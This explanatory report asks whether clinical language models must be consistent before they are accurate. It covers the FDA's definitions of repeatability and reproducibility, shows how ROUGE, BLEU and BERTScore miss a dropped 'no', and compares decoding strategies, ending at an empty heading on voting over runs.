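# Do clinical language models need to be reliable before they are accurate? How consistency and clinical relevance are measured

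## What reliable, consistent and accurate mean for a clinical language model

A clinical language model is a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, used for clinical tasks such as writing visit notes, suggesting diagnoses, advising on treatment and forecasting illness. Researchers have mostly judged these models by how often their output is correct. But the same model can produce different texts from the same patient record, and accuracy does not measure how often that happens or how much the differences matter to the patient.

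Suppose a patient becomes breathless six days after a knee replacement. A doctor enters the history, examination findings and first test results, then asks the model for the most likely diagnosis, making the same request ten times. Each output is a run. Seven runs give pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs, two give pneumonia and one gives heart failure. The usual treatments are anticoagulants for the clot, antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia and diuretics for heart failure, so the patient's treatment depends on which diagnosis the doctor acts on. In an ordinary shift, the doctor would ask once and see only one run.

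### Why the same record yields different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the input and everything written so far, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A rule called the decoding strategy then picks one, the model adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. For an input x and an output made of the tokens y₁ to y_L, the probability of the whole text is the product of these steps:

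P(y₁ … y_L | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁ … y_{L−1})

Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) explain in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* that runs differ mainly because the model samples its tokens. Sampling means picking each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. Suppose that after the words "The most likely diagnosis is" the model assigns 0.7 to "pulmonary", 0.2 to "pneumonia" and 0.1 to "heart". Ten draws will then often look much like the ten runs above. Every later probability depends on the tokens already chosen, so after a draw of "pneumonia" the rest of the answer will tend to support a diagnosis of infection and recommend antibiotics.

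Shyr and colleagues acknowledge that doctors also disagree with one another, but argue that a clinician can explain a conclusion and put it in context, whereas a model's output comes with no rigorous account of how much it might have varied. Some of this variation is deliberate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024), which regulates medical devices, noted in questions for an advisory committee that makers can intend a generative product to give different outputs for the same input. That may be harmless in a friendly reply to a patient's message.

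### Which outputs have one right answer

*Bridging the gap* (Workum, van de Sande and colleagues, 2025) describes models that summarise medical records, write discharge documents, draft replies to patients and support clinical decisions. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts such tasks by how much the software may do on its own. At the lowest level, it explains what an MRI scan is. At the next, it extracts the medication list from a discharge note, and at the one above that, it judges whether an MRI suits a particular patient. At the top level, it gathers earlier results and drafts an order for a clinician to sign.

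A few of these tasks have one right answer. The extracted medication list is correct if it matches the discharge note. Examiners write medical licensing questions to have a single best answer, which makes them easy to score, though Ye and colleagues warn that answering them correctly is not enough for clinical use. The breathless patient's final diagnosis also has one right answer, at least once a CT scan of the lung arteries has shown a clot or ruled one out.

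Before the scan, the doctor needs a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and more than one such list is defensible. The ten runs together give a fair list that a single run would not show, with embolism first, pneumonia second and heart failure third. But seven runs in ten does not mean a 70% chance of a clot, because the frequencies come from the model's probabilities for words and nobody has checked them against what happened to similar patients.

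A visit note has no single correct version, because two good doctors would write up the same patient differently and both notes could serve equally well. Individual statements in a note can still be wrong, such as when it records surgery on the right knee but the operation was on the left. Evaluators therefore check notes against the source for omissions and fabrications, as Ye and colleagues describe for summaries.

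A forecast can be checked once the outcome is known. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) trains a model on health records to predict how a patient's condition will develop, and tests it at time points before the outcome has occurred. *InterGenEHR+* (2026) instead generates fictional courses of illness on request, for patients on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. These can't be checked against a real patient's record, so four clinicians rated them from 1 to 5 on questions such as plausibility and fit with the requested scenario. Their ratings come close to measuring clinical relevance, which is whether clinicians consider an output plausible for the patient and important to their care.

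### Accuracy, consistency and the FDA's two definitions

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct against a reference standard, the best available way of establishing the truth. If a CT scan shows a clot and the model reports one in 7 of 10 runs, its accuracy on that patient is 7 out of 10. A study can also run the model once on each of many patients and report the share it gets right, which measures accuracy across patients rather than across repeated runs on one patient.

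Consistency is how alike a model's outputs are, whether or not they are correct, so measuring it requires no scan. For this patient, ten runs that all gave pneumonia would be perfectly consistent and all wrong. Seeing the same wrong answer each time would reassure a doctor who reran the model to check it.

Consistency is always relative to a set of conditions. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, quoted by Shyr and colleagues, uses those conditions to distinguish repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is "the closeness of agreement of repeated measurements taken under the same conditions", and reproducibility is the closeness of agreement "under different, pre-specified conditions".

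The FDA's example is a device placed on the body to read a physiological signal. Repeatability means the same patient, operator and device, and reproducibility means the same patient with other operators and other devices. Applying these terms to text takes some interpretation. Shyr and colleagues use repeatability for runs with the same model, instructions, settings and case, so the doctor's ten runs are a small repeatability test. For reproducibility, they keep the model and the case but change the instructions, asking in one version for step-by-step deduction and in another for Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior probability and updates it with each finding.

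That is a fairly large change. A gentler test would be to reword the case, for example by writing "short of breath" for "breathless", or to list the medicines in another order. From here on, reproducibility means consistency across conditions that should not matter, with rewording as the standard example. Deciding what should not matter is a clinical judgement, and the FDA's term "pre-specified" usefully requires someone to make it before seeing the results. Adding "her left calf is swollen" to the record should change the answer, since a swollen calf suggests a clot in the leg. A model whose output never changed would miss this, however well it scored on agreement.

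### When two outputs count as the same

These definitions depend on deciding when two outputs agree. One run might recommend "CT pulmonary angiogram and treatment-dose heparin" and another "start full anticoagulation with heparin and scan the lung arteries for a clot". The wording is almost entirely different, but a ward team would do the same things after reading either. Two outputs are clinically equivalent when they would lead to the same care for the patient.

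Similar wording can also have different clinical meanings. "Enoxaparin 40 mg once daily" is a dose for preventing clots, while "enoxaparin 1 mg/kg twice daily" is a dose for treating them. *Automated Pathologic TN Classification Prediction and Rationale Generation*, a study of lung cancer pathology reports, notes that a small difference in a term, a number or a stage can change what a sentence means medically, so it counts exact matches and matches in meaning separately.

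The definition leaves some cases open to judgment. Suppose one run recommends apixaban and another rivaroxaban, two anticoagulant tablets that doctors use for the same purpose. Strictly, the care differs because the patient goes home with a different drug on a different schedule, but many clinicians would call the two answers equivalent. Researchers have to decide in advance how to count such cases, and a study that counts them as equivalent will report higher consistency.

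### What "reliable" covers

In everyday speech, a reliable adviser is one who is usually right, and much of the research also includes correctness in reliability. *Are LLMs reliable?* (2025), which has models write clinical notes several times from each transcript of a role-played consultation, defines reliability as stability across those repeats plus correctness. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) likewise calls for assessing accuracy and stability together before describing a model as reliable enough for clinical work. Other researchers use the word only for consistency. Workum and colleagues treat accuracy and consistency as separate criteria and tie reliability to consistency, meaning outputs that are reproducible and stable over time. Shyr and colleagues also treat measuring variability as an assessment of reliability that complements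 accuracy.

This report uses "reliability" in the narrower sense, as the umbrella term for repeatability and reproducibility, which does not include correctness. If "reliable" meant both steady and correct, the question of whether a model must be reliable before it is accurate would have a trivial answer, because accuracy would be part of the definition. In the narrower sense, a model that answers "pneumonia" on all ten runs, and on ten more with the case reworded, is reliable even if the patient does not have pneumonia.

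### Three ways to take the question

Even with these terms defined, the question "Do clinical language models need to be reliable before they are accurate?" can mean three things, and people who disagree about the answer may be interpreting it differently.

A model can be accurate without being reliable. Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 patients. One gives the same answers on every run, 70 right and 30 wrong. The other has a 70% chance of being right about each patient on each run, so its answers vary. Both have an expected accuracy of 70%, and a test with one run per patient cannot distinguish them. The evidence also suggests that accuracy and reliability are separate properties. Shyr and colleagues found no general link between their consistency scores and diagnostic accuracy, and *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* reaches a similar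 conclusion for small models. However, when a case has only one right answer, a model that is correct on every run must also give clinically equivalent answers on every run. This does not hold when several answers are acceptable, because the model could give a different acceptable answer each time.

Developers may take the question to be whether they should make a model's answers consistent before making them more accurate. The FDA's draft guidance gives some support for that order. For a device that outputs a number, such as a probability of disease, it suggests summarising repeated measurements on the same patient by their standard deviation and their coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. Scores of 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74 for one patient have a standard deviation of 0.04 and a coefficient of variation of about 6%. The FDA writes that reducing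 this spread may be a low-cost way to improve the product and its chances in a later pivotal study, the main clinical trial of whether it works. The cost is low partly because nobody has to establish the true diagnosis. Ten runs on the breathless patient take a little computing time, while finding out which of them are correct takes a CT scan. But the FDA says only that this may help, and its suggestion concerns numerical outputs. A standard deviation can't be calculated for a diagnosis in words, and reducing the spread doesn't help if the answers are still wrong.

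The FDA has not proposed requiring a clinical language model to pass a reliability test before its accuracy is evaluated. In November 2024, its Digital Health Advisory Committee recommended that premarket evaluation describe a generative device's repeatability and reproducibility. According to the FDA's summary, the same recommendation also covers error rates, hallucination rates and expert evaluation, without specifying an order. In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA calls diagnostic accuracy the key performance assessment for a diagnostic device and exempts some devices from precision studies, for instance where repeated use would expose patients to radiation. That reason does not apply to a language model, which can process a stored record repeatedly without involving the patient.

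The newest document, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), is a summary by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. It lists ten elements that the agency would like benchmarks to cover. One is "robustness, reliability, reproducibility", tested with repeated runs, paraphrases and changes in the order of the input. Others include clinical knowledge and the recognition of emergencies. The summary also does not say that a model must meet the reliability element before the others.

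None of these texts is binding yet. Innolitics summarises the FDA's August 2026 paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the agency describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The 2025 guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it was a priority for the coming fiscal year. Workum and colleagues point out that software that only drafts messages or summarises charts may fall outside device law, which leaves the decision to hospitals. They come close to setting a pass mark by advising hospitals to adjust a model's settings or instructions if its results are inconsistent, and to try a different model for that task if the inconsistency remains.

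## Why text-similarity scores miss clinical meaning

Reading every note by hand takes clinicians' time, so researchers often use a text-similarity score to check a clinical language model for accuracy or consistency. The score measures how closely an output resembles a reference text, usually one written by a clinician. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore are common choices. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) warns that such scores were meant for shorter, more constrained text than language models usually write. They can also go wrong on a single short sentence.

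### How ROUGE and BLEU count words

ROUGE compares the words of the output with the words of the reference. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words:

Precision = shared words ÷ words in the output

Recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the output contains words the reference lacks, and recall falls when the output leaves out words the reference has. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

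Suppose the breathless patient's CT scan shows no clot, and the radiologist's report reads "No evidence of pulmonary embolism". One model output reads "Evidence of pulmonary embolism". All four of its words appear in the reference, so precision is 4/4. Four of the reference's five words appear in the output, so recall is 4/5 and F1 is 0.89. Another output reads "Pulmonary arteries are clear, without filling defect". A radiologist might describe the same scan this way, because a clot shows up as a gap in the dye that fills the arteries. This output shares only "pulmonary" with the reference, so precision is 1/7, recall is 1/5 and F1 is 0.17.

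| Output | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Evidence of pulmonary embolism" | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| "Pulmonary arteries are clear, without filling defect" | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0 |

The dangerous output gets the higher similarity score. A doctor who relied on it might give full-dose anticoagulants for a nonexistent clot to a patient with a week-old surgical wound.

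Other versions of ROUGE take word order into account. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Neither helps here, since ROUGE-L gives the same 0.89 and 0.17, and ROUGE-2 gives 0.86 and 0. Published ROUGE scores also need some care, because papers use the name for different quantities. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) defines ROUGE as recall alone, while *Large Language Models for Disease Diagnosis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an F1 score.

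BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is built on precision. It takes the share of the output's single words that occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares:

BLEU = BP × exp(¼ × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄))

p₁ to p₄ are the four shares, and BP is a brevity penalty that lowers the score of an output shorter than its reference. For "Evidence of pulmonary embolism", all four shares are 1, so its BLEU equals the brevity penalty for the missing word, exp(1 − 5/4) = 0.78. The correct paraphrase shares no two-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU is 0.

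Length makes the problem worse. If a model copies a 100-word report exactly but drops one "no", ROUGE-1 is 0.995.

### What BERTScore repairs

BERTScore compares words by learned vectors instead of requiring exact matches. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in its sentence, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. BERTScore finds the most similar reference word for each output word and averages these similarities to get precision. For recall, it finds the most similar output word for each reference word and averages those similarities. F1 combines precision and recall as before.

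BERTScore handles many synonyms. "No sign of a clot in the lung arteries" shares only "no" and "of" with the radiologist's sentence, so its ROUGE-1 score is 0.29. BERTScore can match "sign" with "evidence", "clot" with "embolism" and "lung" with "pulmonary", which raises the score.

Comparing word vectors helps much less when "no" is missing. Each word of "Evidence of pulmonary embolism" still closely matches a word in the reference, "No evidence of pulmonary embolism". If those similarities were 0.95 and the best match for "No" were only 0.60, precision would be 0.95, recall 0.88 and F1 0.91. The vectors depend on context, so "embolism" after "no" differs a little from "embolism" on its own, but averaging over all the words mostly hides the difference.

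*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested text-similarity scores on chest X-ray reports. A language model rewrote passages so that each changed in one respect, either harmfully or harmlessly, and clinicians checked all 400 resulting pairs. Among the negation pairs, a harmful rewrite might turn "No evidence of pneumothorax" (air trapped around the lung) into "Pneumothorax is present", while a harmless one might turn "No pleural effusion is seen" (fluid around the lung) into "There is no definite pleural effusion". The harmful pairs scored higher on all three measures, averaging 83 out of 100 on BLEU, 89 on ROUGE-L and 98 on BERTScore, compared with 25, 47 and 89 for the harmless pairs.

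Part of that gap comes from the study's design. Li and colleagues kept plenty of unchanged text around the harmful edits and trimmed it from around the harmless ones, so a harmless rewording made up more of its passage. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to ordinary reports, but the result does show that these scores depend on how much text changed. A smaller test, which rewrote four reports at five levels of severity, supports this. Average scores were higher for reports with a single serious error than for those with harmless factual slips, because the serious error changed fewer words.

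### Near-zero scores in radiology

Text-similarity scores can also fail in the opposite way, by giving an acceptable paraphrase a low score. In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) had seven models write reports from chest X-rays and compared them with radiologists' reports. Across full reports, BLEU ranged from 0.002 to 0.02 and ROUGE-L from 0.04 to 0.17, whether the models were general or medical, small or large. Singh and colleagues attribute the low scores to the metrics penalising paraphrase, and give "blunted costophrenic angle" and "trace pleural effusion" as an example of equivalent phrasing.

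The example is a little generous, because a blunted angle, where the sharp corner between the lung and the diaphragm looks filled in, often means a small effusion but can also come from an old scar. Near-zero scores also don't show that the reports were good, since a bad report would score near zero too.

The study also used a logic program to test whether each diagnosis in a report follows from the findings in the same report. Qwen3-VL-8B had the lowest full-report ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, of the seven models and the highest precision on the logic check, 0.94. Lingshu-7B had the highest ROUGE-L and a precision of 0.53. The logic check doesn't establish that the findings match the X-ray, so Qwen3-VL-8B was not necessarily the more accurate model. But the ROUGE-L scores gave no indication of whether either model's diagnoses followed from its findings.

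### How closely the scores have tracked experts

In 2023 there was a reasonable case for using these scores on clinical notes. *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2023) tested 21 automatic scores, not including BLEU, on seven sets of machine-written notes and summaries. Annotators with medical training marked the errors in them, and for three of the sets they counted correct, invented and omitted facts one by one. The paper then correlated each score with the annotators' marks. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

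The recall version of BERTScore had an average correlation of 0.49 with a combined mark for correct facts, invented facts and omissions, and the recall version of ROUGE-1 averaged 0.48. By comparison, the expert annotators' average correlation with each other was 0.67.

The average combines omitted and invented facts, which the metrics detect unequally well. BERTScore recall had a correlation of −0.47 with the rate of omitted facts, so notes that left out more tended to score lower. Its correlation with invented facts was only −0.19, because recall measures how much of the reference reappears in the output, and adding a made-up history of blood clots doesn't reduce that. ROUGE-1 precision did better on invented facts (−0.35) and worse on omitted ones (−0.23), and its correlation with the combined mark was 0.22.

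The results also depended on the notes, with ROUGE-1 F1 reaching 0.73 on long consultation notes but only 0.33 on short ones written from doctor–patient dialogues. Some of the high figures may overstate how well the scores work, because clinicians had prepared the reference notes in the consultation collection by editing a model's draft, which makes shared wording more likely. Even so, Ben Abacha and colleagues concluded that a few scores, including ROUGE-1 recall and BERTScore recall, could be relied on to evaluate notes. *MEDEC* (2024), a benchmark for finding and correcting errors in clinical notes, adopted ROUGE-1 and BERTScore based on that work.

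Later comparisons with clinicians' ratings are less encouraging. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026), three specialists rated the accuracy of answers to 25 questions about rare disorders of the lymphatic system. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) contains 16,041 expert judgements of answers to medical questions in English and Chinese. Many of the questions have reference answers from several doctors. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026), two critical care clinicians scored an emergency triage tool's output on 40 cases.

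| Study | ROUGE-L | BLEU | BERTScore | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Yim and colleagues, English sets | 0.15–0.20 | 0.18–0.23 | 0.20–0.41 | 0.38–0.39 |
| Heerschap and colleagues | 0.18 | – | 0.32 | 0.22 |

*Correlation with clinicians' ratings. The judges, language models that grade outputs, are GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 respectively. Yim and colleagues' figures are averages of three correlation coefficients, and their BLEU is a variant for several references. Heerschap and colleagues' ROUGE and BERTScore figures are for summary completeness and relevance.*

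Disagreement among clinicians can't explain the low figures in the rare-disease study, because the three specialists agreed closely (their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.85). GPT-4's 0.76 is weaker evidence, though, because GPT-4 graded other models against its own answers. Zhao and colleagues used those answers as the references because the specialists had rated them highest. The four open-weight judges used the same references and still reached between 0.51 and 0.61, well above BERTScore.

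The triage study shows that a high similarity score can mean little. The tool's outputs closely matched the clinicians' reference texts, with a BERTScore of 0.97 and a BLEU of 0.72, but its average rating was 4.63 out of 6. A second tool, which had no reference texts, averaged 5.75. GPT-5.2 as a judge did no better than the similarity scores on this task, so replacing them with a model judge may not be an improvement.

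### Are they still worth using?

Similarity scores have practical advantages. In their review of research on diagnosis, Zhou and colleagues credit automated measures with low cost, good reproducibility and easy scaling, but note that they cannot take account of context. Once the references exist, scoring another thousand outputs costs almost nothing. The same software also gives the same two texts the same score every time, whereas a language model used as a judge may give different scores. Heerschap and colleagues ran their model judge seven times per rating and used the median.

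That reproducibility doesn't always hold across papers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *RadEval* that researchers have calculated BERTScore with different underlying models, numbers of layers and rescaling, so scores of 0.85 in one study and 0.80 in another may not be comparable. BERTScore's underlying models also have a length limit, often 512 tokens, and 31% of the notes in one collection that Ben Abacha and colleagues used were longer than that.

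Text-similarity scores are easier to defend as a way to track one system on one task. If ROUGE falls by ten points on the same 500 notes after a developer changes a model's instructions, the drop is worth investigating. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), a study of how padded notes and overstated diagnoses affect model-written summaries, uses ROUGE-L and BERTScore this way, reporting changes in points. To find out whether a planted diagnosis had carried over into a summary, it used a separate check that labelled the diagnosis as confirmed, still possible or absent.

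Xu and colleagues' data allow a direct test of this argument. Radiologists counted the clinically significant errors in three candidate reports for each of 208 X-ray examinations. When the researchers pooled all the reports, BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore had no detectable relation to the number of errors. When they compared only reports on the same examination, higher BLEU and BERTScore were associated with fewer errors, but the link was weak (rank correlations of −0.15 and −0.16). Excluding ties, the report with the higher BERTScore had fewer clinically significant errors in about 58% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

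Similarity scores match human judgment better when averaged over many cases, because errors in the individual scores partly cancel out. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) tested models on short answers to medical questions and found a correlation of 0.80 between each model's BERTScore and the share of its answers that people marked correct. With a model as the judge, the correlation was 0.98. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* concludes that the automatic scores suit its task poorly, but its six models rank the same by average ROUGE-1 as by experts' average relevance ratings, except that second and third place are swapped. Six models is a small sample, though, and in the rare-disease study several similarity scores ranked DeepSeek-R1-8B fairly high although the specialists rated it lowest.

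So the defence holds for noticing large changes in a system's average output, but not for approving a particular output, which is what the doctor with the breathless patient needs. Combining scores doesn't solve the problem either. *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026), a study of clinical notes, averages seven similarity scores to reduce the influence of any one of them, but five of the seven count shared words or characters, and a dropped "no" barely changes those five. The study also uses two models to grade each note. *MedHELM* (2025), a large benchmark of medical tasks, reports ROUGE and BERTScore only as secondary measures because they align poorly with clinical judgement.

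### One reference, several acceptable answers

Even if text-similarity scores handled synonyms and negation better, comparing against a single reference would still be a problem. Before a patient's scan, a doctor might write the differential diagnosis as "pulmonary embolism, pneumonia, heart failure". A model might list "pulmonary embolism, heart attack, collapsed lung", which is also defensible. Its ROUGE-1 score against the doctor's list is 0.55, and part of that comes from matching the word "heart" in heart attack and heart failure, which are different conditions. Another model might list only "pneumonia, heart failure" and score 0.75, even though it leaves out pulmonary embolism, the diagnosis most likely to kill the patient quickly.

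Clinical notes can also describe the same complaint in different words. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) gives the example of a complaint that one clinician records as a "burning chest sensation", another as "heartburn" and a third as gastroesophageal reflux disease. The first two share no words, and the third names a cause, which may be wrong for that patient. A reference contains whichever version its writer chose. *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* attributes the low correlations it found partly to this, because the scores measure similarity to only one of many summaries that would meet the experts' criteria.

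Collecting more reference answers helps only as far as they cover the acceptable answers. Yim and colleagues had several doctors' answers for many questions and tried scoring each output against only the closest one. On the three English sets, BERTScore's correlation with the doctors' ratings was 0.33, 0.41 and 0.22, about the same as when they averaged over all the references.

Even a perfect measure of meaning would give a lower score to the list with heart attack and collapsed lung, because its meaning differs from that of the doctor's list. *Beyond Literal Summarization* similarly points out that model judges can reject valid notes if their instructions define correctness too narrowly. Evaluators have to decide which differences matter for the patient, either by rating the output directly or by writing a rubric, a list of criteria that allows more than one good answer.

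## What decoding strategies change in a clinical answer

The decoding strategy picks each token, so two hospitals could give the same model the same record and get different diagnoses only because their decoding settings differ. In the earlier example of the breathless patient, the model's answer opens with "pulmonary" with probability 0.7, "pneumonia" with probability 0.2 and "heart" with probability 0.1. We assume these openings lead to diagnoses of pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and heart failure, respectively.

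### How each strategy picks the words

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. If a model assigns 70% probability to "pulmonary embolism" and 30% to other diagnoses, greedy decoding produces "pulmonary embolism" on every run. A doctor who asked ten times would see ten identical answers and no sign of the other diagnoses.

Beam search is also deterministic, but it keeps several partial texts instead of one. At each step it extends them with every possible next token, multiplies the probabilities and keeps the most probable few. Suppose a differently worded question makes the model open with "acute" at 0.40 and "pulmonary" at 0.35. The most probable next words are "bronchitis" at 0.3 after "acute" and "embolism" at 0.9 after "pulmonary". Greedy decoding takes "acute" and outputs "acute bronchitis", which has a probability of 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12. Beam search with two partial texts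 keeps both openings and outputs "pulmonary embolism", which has a probability of 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315.

The other common strategies draw tokens at random. Temperature, written T, controls how strongly the draw favours the leading token:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged, a lower temperature concentrates them on the most likely token, and a higher one makes them more even. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, so a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding.

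Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the group grows when probability is spread across more tokens. Both methods rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, then draw the next token from them.

| Strategy | Embolism | Pneumonia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding or beam search | 100% | 0% | 0% |
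| Sampling, T = 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| Sampling, T = 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| Top-k with k = 2, or top-p with p = 0.9 | 78% | 22% | 0% |

*Expected share of runs giving each diagnosis. The model and the patient are the same in every row.*

Halving the temperature raises embolism from 70% to 91% of runs without any new information about the patient. Decoding strategies add no clinical knowledge, because they only choose words using probabilities the model has already assigned. If the model gives a heart attack a probability of one in a thousand, greedy decoding will never name it and sampling almost never will. A very high temperature would make it appear more often, but would also produce more of the other unlikely words.

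Greedy decoding has an advantage for a doctor who asks once, because it returns the most likely diagnosis, embolism, while sampling returns a less likely one three times in ten. If the patient has pneumonia, though, greedy decoding is wrong every time, while sampling is right on one run in five. Sampling also needs enough runs to be informative. Ten runs have a 97% chance of including a diagnosis other than embolism, but a 35% chance of missing heart failure.

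The doctor could also ask for a differential diagnosis instead of a single answer. Greedy decoding might then list all three conditions on every run, so it hides the alternatives mainly when the question allows only one answer.

### Beam search ranks first on word overlap

*A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* (Presacan, Nik and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 strategies, five deterministic and six random. It tested open models of up to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 100 samples from each of five tasks. The tasks were translating medical text between German and English, summarising research articles, answering flashcard questions, replying to health queries and captioning medical images. None involved diagnosing a patient or writing a clinical note.

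Beam search had the best average rank, and top-k, top-p and a related method called eta sampling had the worst. But the overall advantage of deterministic strategies was tiny, with a median gain in ROUGE of 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dropping a single "no" from a 100-word report lowers its ROUGE-1 score by more than that, 0.005.

Some gaps between strategies are larger than the median suggests. MedAlpaca 7B, a medical model, scored 0.42 on the flashcard questions with beam search and 0.30 with eta sampling. Scores also varied more between strategies for medical models than for general models, so a hospital that tests a medical model under one strategy can't assume the results hold under another. But when Presacan and colleagues tested each task separately, no pair of strategies differed significantly.

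Judging decoding by text similarity is also partly circular. Beam search searches for highly probable text, which tends to use common phrasing, as does a reference in ordinary medical prose. Sampling sometimes picks a rarer word, which lowers the ROUGE score even when the meaning is the same. MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of outputs resembles a set of human texts, gave a different order, with beam search ninth of 11 for the largest model on the health queries.

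BERTScore varied by only about 0.2% of its average between decoding strategies, compared with 2.9% for ROUGE. This could mean that the choice of strategy rarely changes an answer's meaning, or that BERTScore rarely detects changes in meaning, such as a missing "no".

No clinician rated the outputs. Presacan and colleagues took the health queries from HealthBench, a benchmark with marking criteria from medical professionals, but they compared the replies with physicians' own answers instead of applying the criteria. They warn that the choice of decoding strategy could produce unsafe dosage recommendations. This is plausible, since changing one token can change a preventive dose of enoxaparin, but they didn't count dosing errors. They compared strategies with one another and didn't measure how often repeated runs of the same strategy agree.

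### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but it may still give different text from one run to the next, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change a sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A graphics chip adds thousands of numbers for each token, in an order that can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling at once.

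Rounding doesn't change which token the model picks when one has a probability of 0.7 and the next has 0.2. But a model that writes 500 tokens of reasoning before its diagnosis makes 500 such choices, and at some of them the top two tokens will be almost tied. Rounding can then decide between them, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

In *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026) tested four small medical models on 91 exam questions in paediatric endocrinology, with sampling switched off. They then repeated the test on a second machine with a newer build of CUDA, the software that runs calculations on Nvidia's chips. They kept the models, instructions and decoding settings the same.

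| Model | Same option both times | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetica-7B | 75% | +1.1 |
| Diabetica-o1 | 63% | −2.2 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 60% | +4.4 |
| Meditron3-8B | 45% | +1.1 |

None of the accuracy changes was statistically significant. The models got about a third of the questions right, so they could swap one wrong option for another without affecting the score, and gains on some questions could offset losses on others. Comparing accuracy before and after the upgrade would not have shown that 25% to 55% of the answers had changed, depending on the model.

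D'Amario and colleagues attribute the shift to the CUDA build, but the second machine also had a different graphics chip, so the comparison can't separate their effects. This matters little for a hospital, because an ordinary equipment upgrade changes both. The more important caveat is that the study tested only weak models. A stronger model that clearly favours one option would probably change its answer less often.

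### Which models still let users set the temperature

Users of many current models can't choose a temperature. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.2 tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. The earlier Claude Fable 5 accepts only a temperature of 1 and a top-p of at least 0.99, according to the Amazon Web Services page *Claude Fable 5*. Documentation for Moonshot's Kimi models says that users cannot change the temperature of a recent version.

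OpenAI's models have followed a similar pattern. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on its developer forum, quotes an error message rejecting a temperature of 0.1 because the model supports only the default of 1. In another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a user's table indicates that reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepted them with reasoning switched off. OpenAI has since released successors to the models in both threads.

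Consumer chatbots also don't let users set the temperature. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 Thinking through the ChatGPT website, so they could not control its temperature.

Some services accept sampling settings without applying them. OpenRouter passes requests on to many providers' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that it ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for that model. A researcher could request a temperature of zero, get no error message and report a deterministic test even though the model was sampling.

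Hospitals that run open models on their own computers can still choose any decoding strategy, as Presacan and D'Amario did. Workum and colleagues advise adjusting a model's settings when its results are inconsistent, which is therefore easiest with these models. With many closed models, a hospital can change the instructions or repeat the request but can't turn off sampling.

### Voting over several runs

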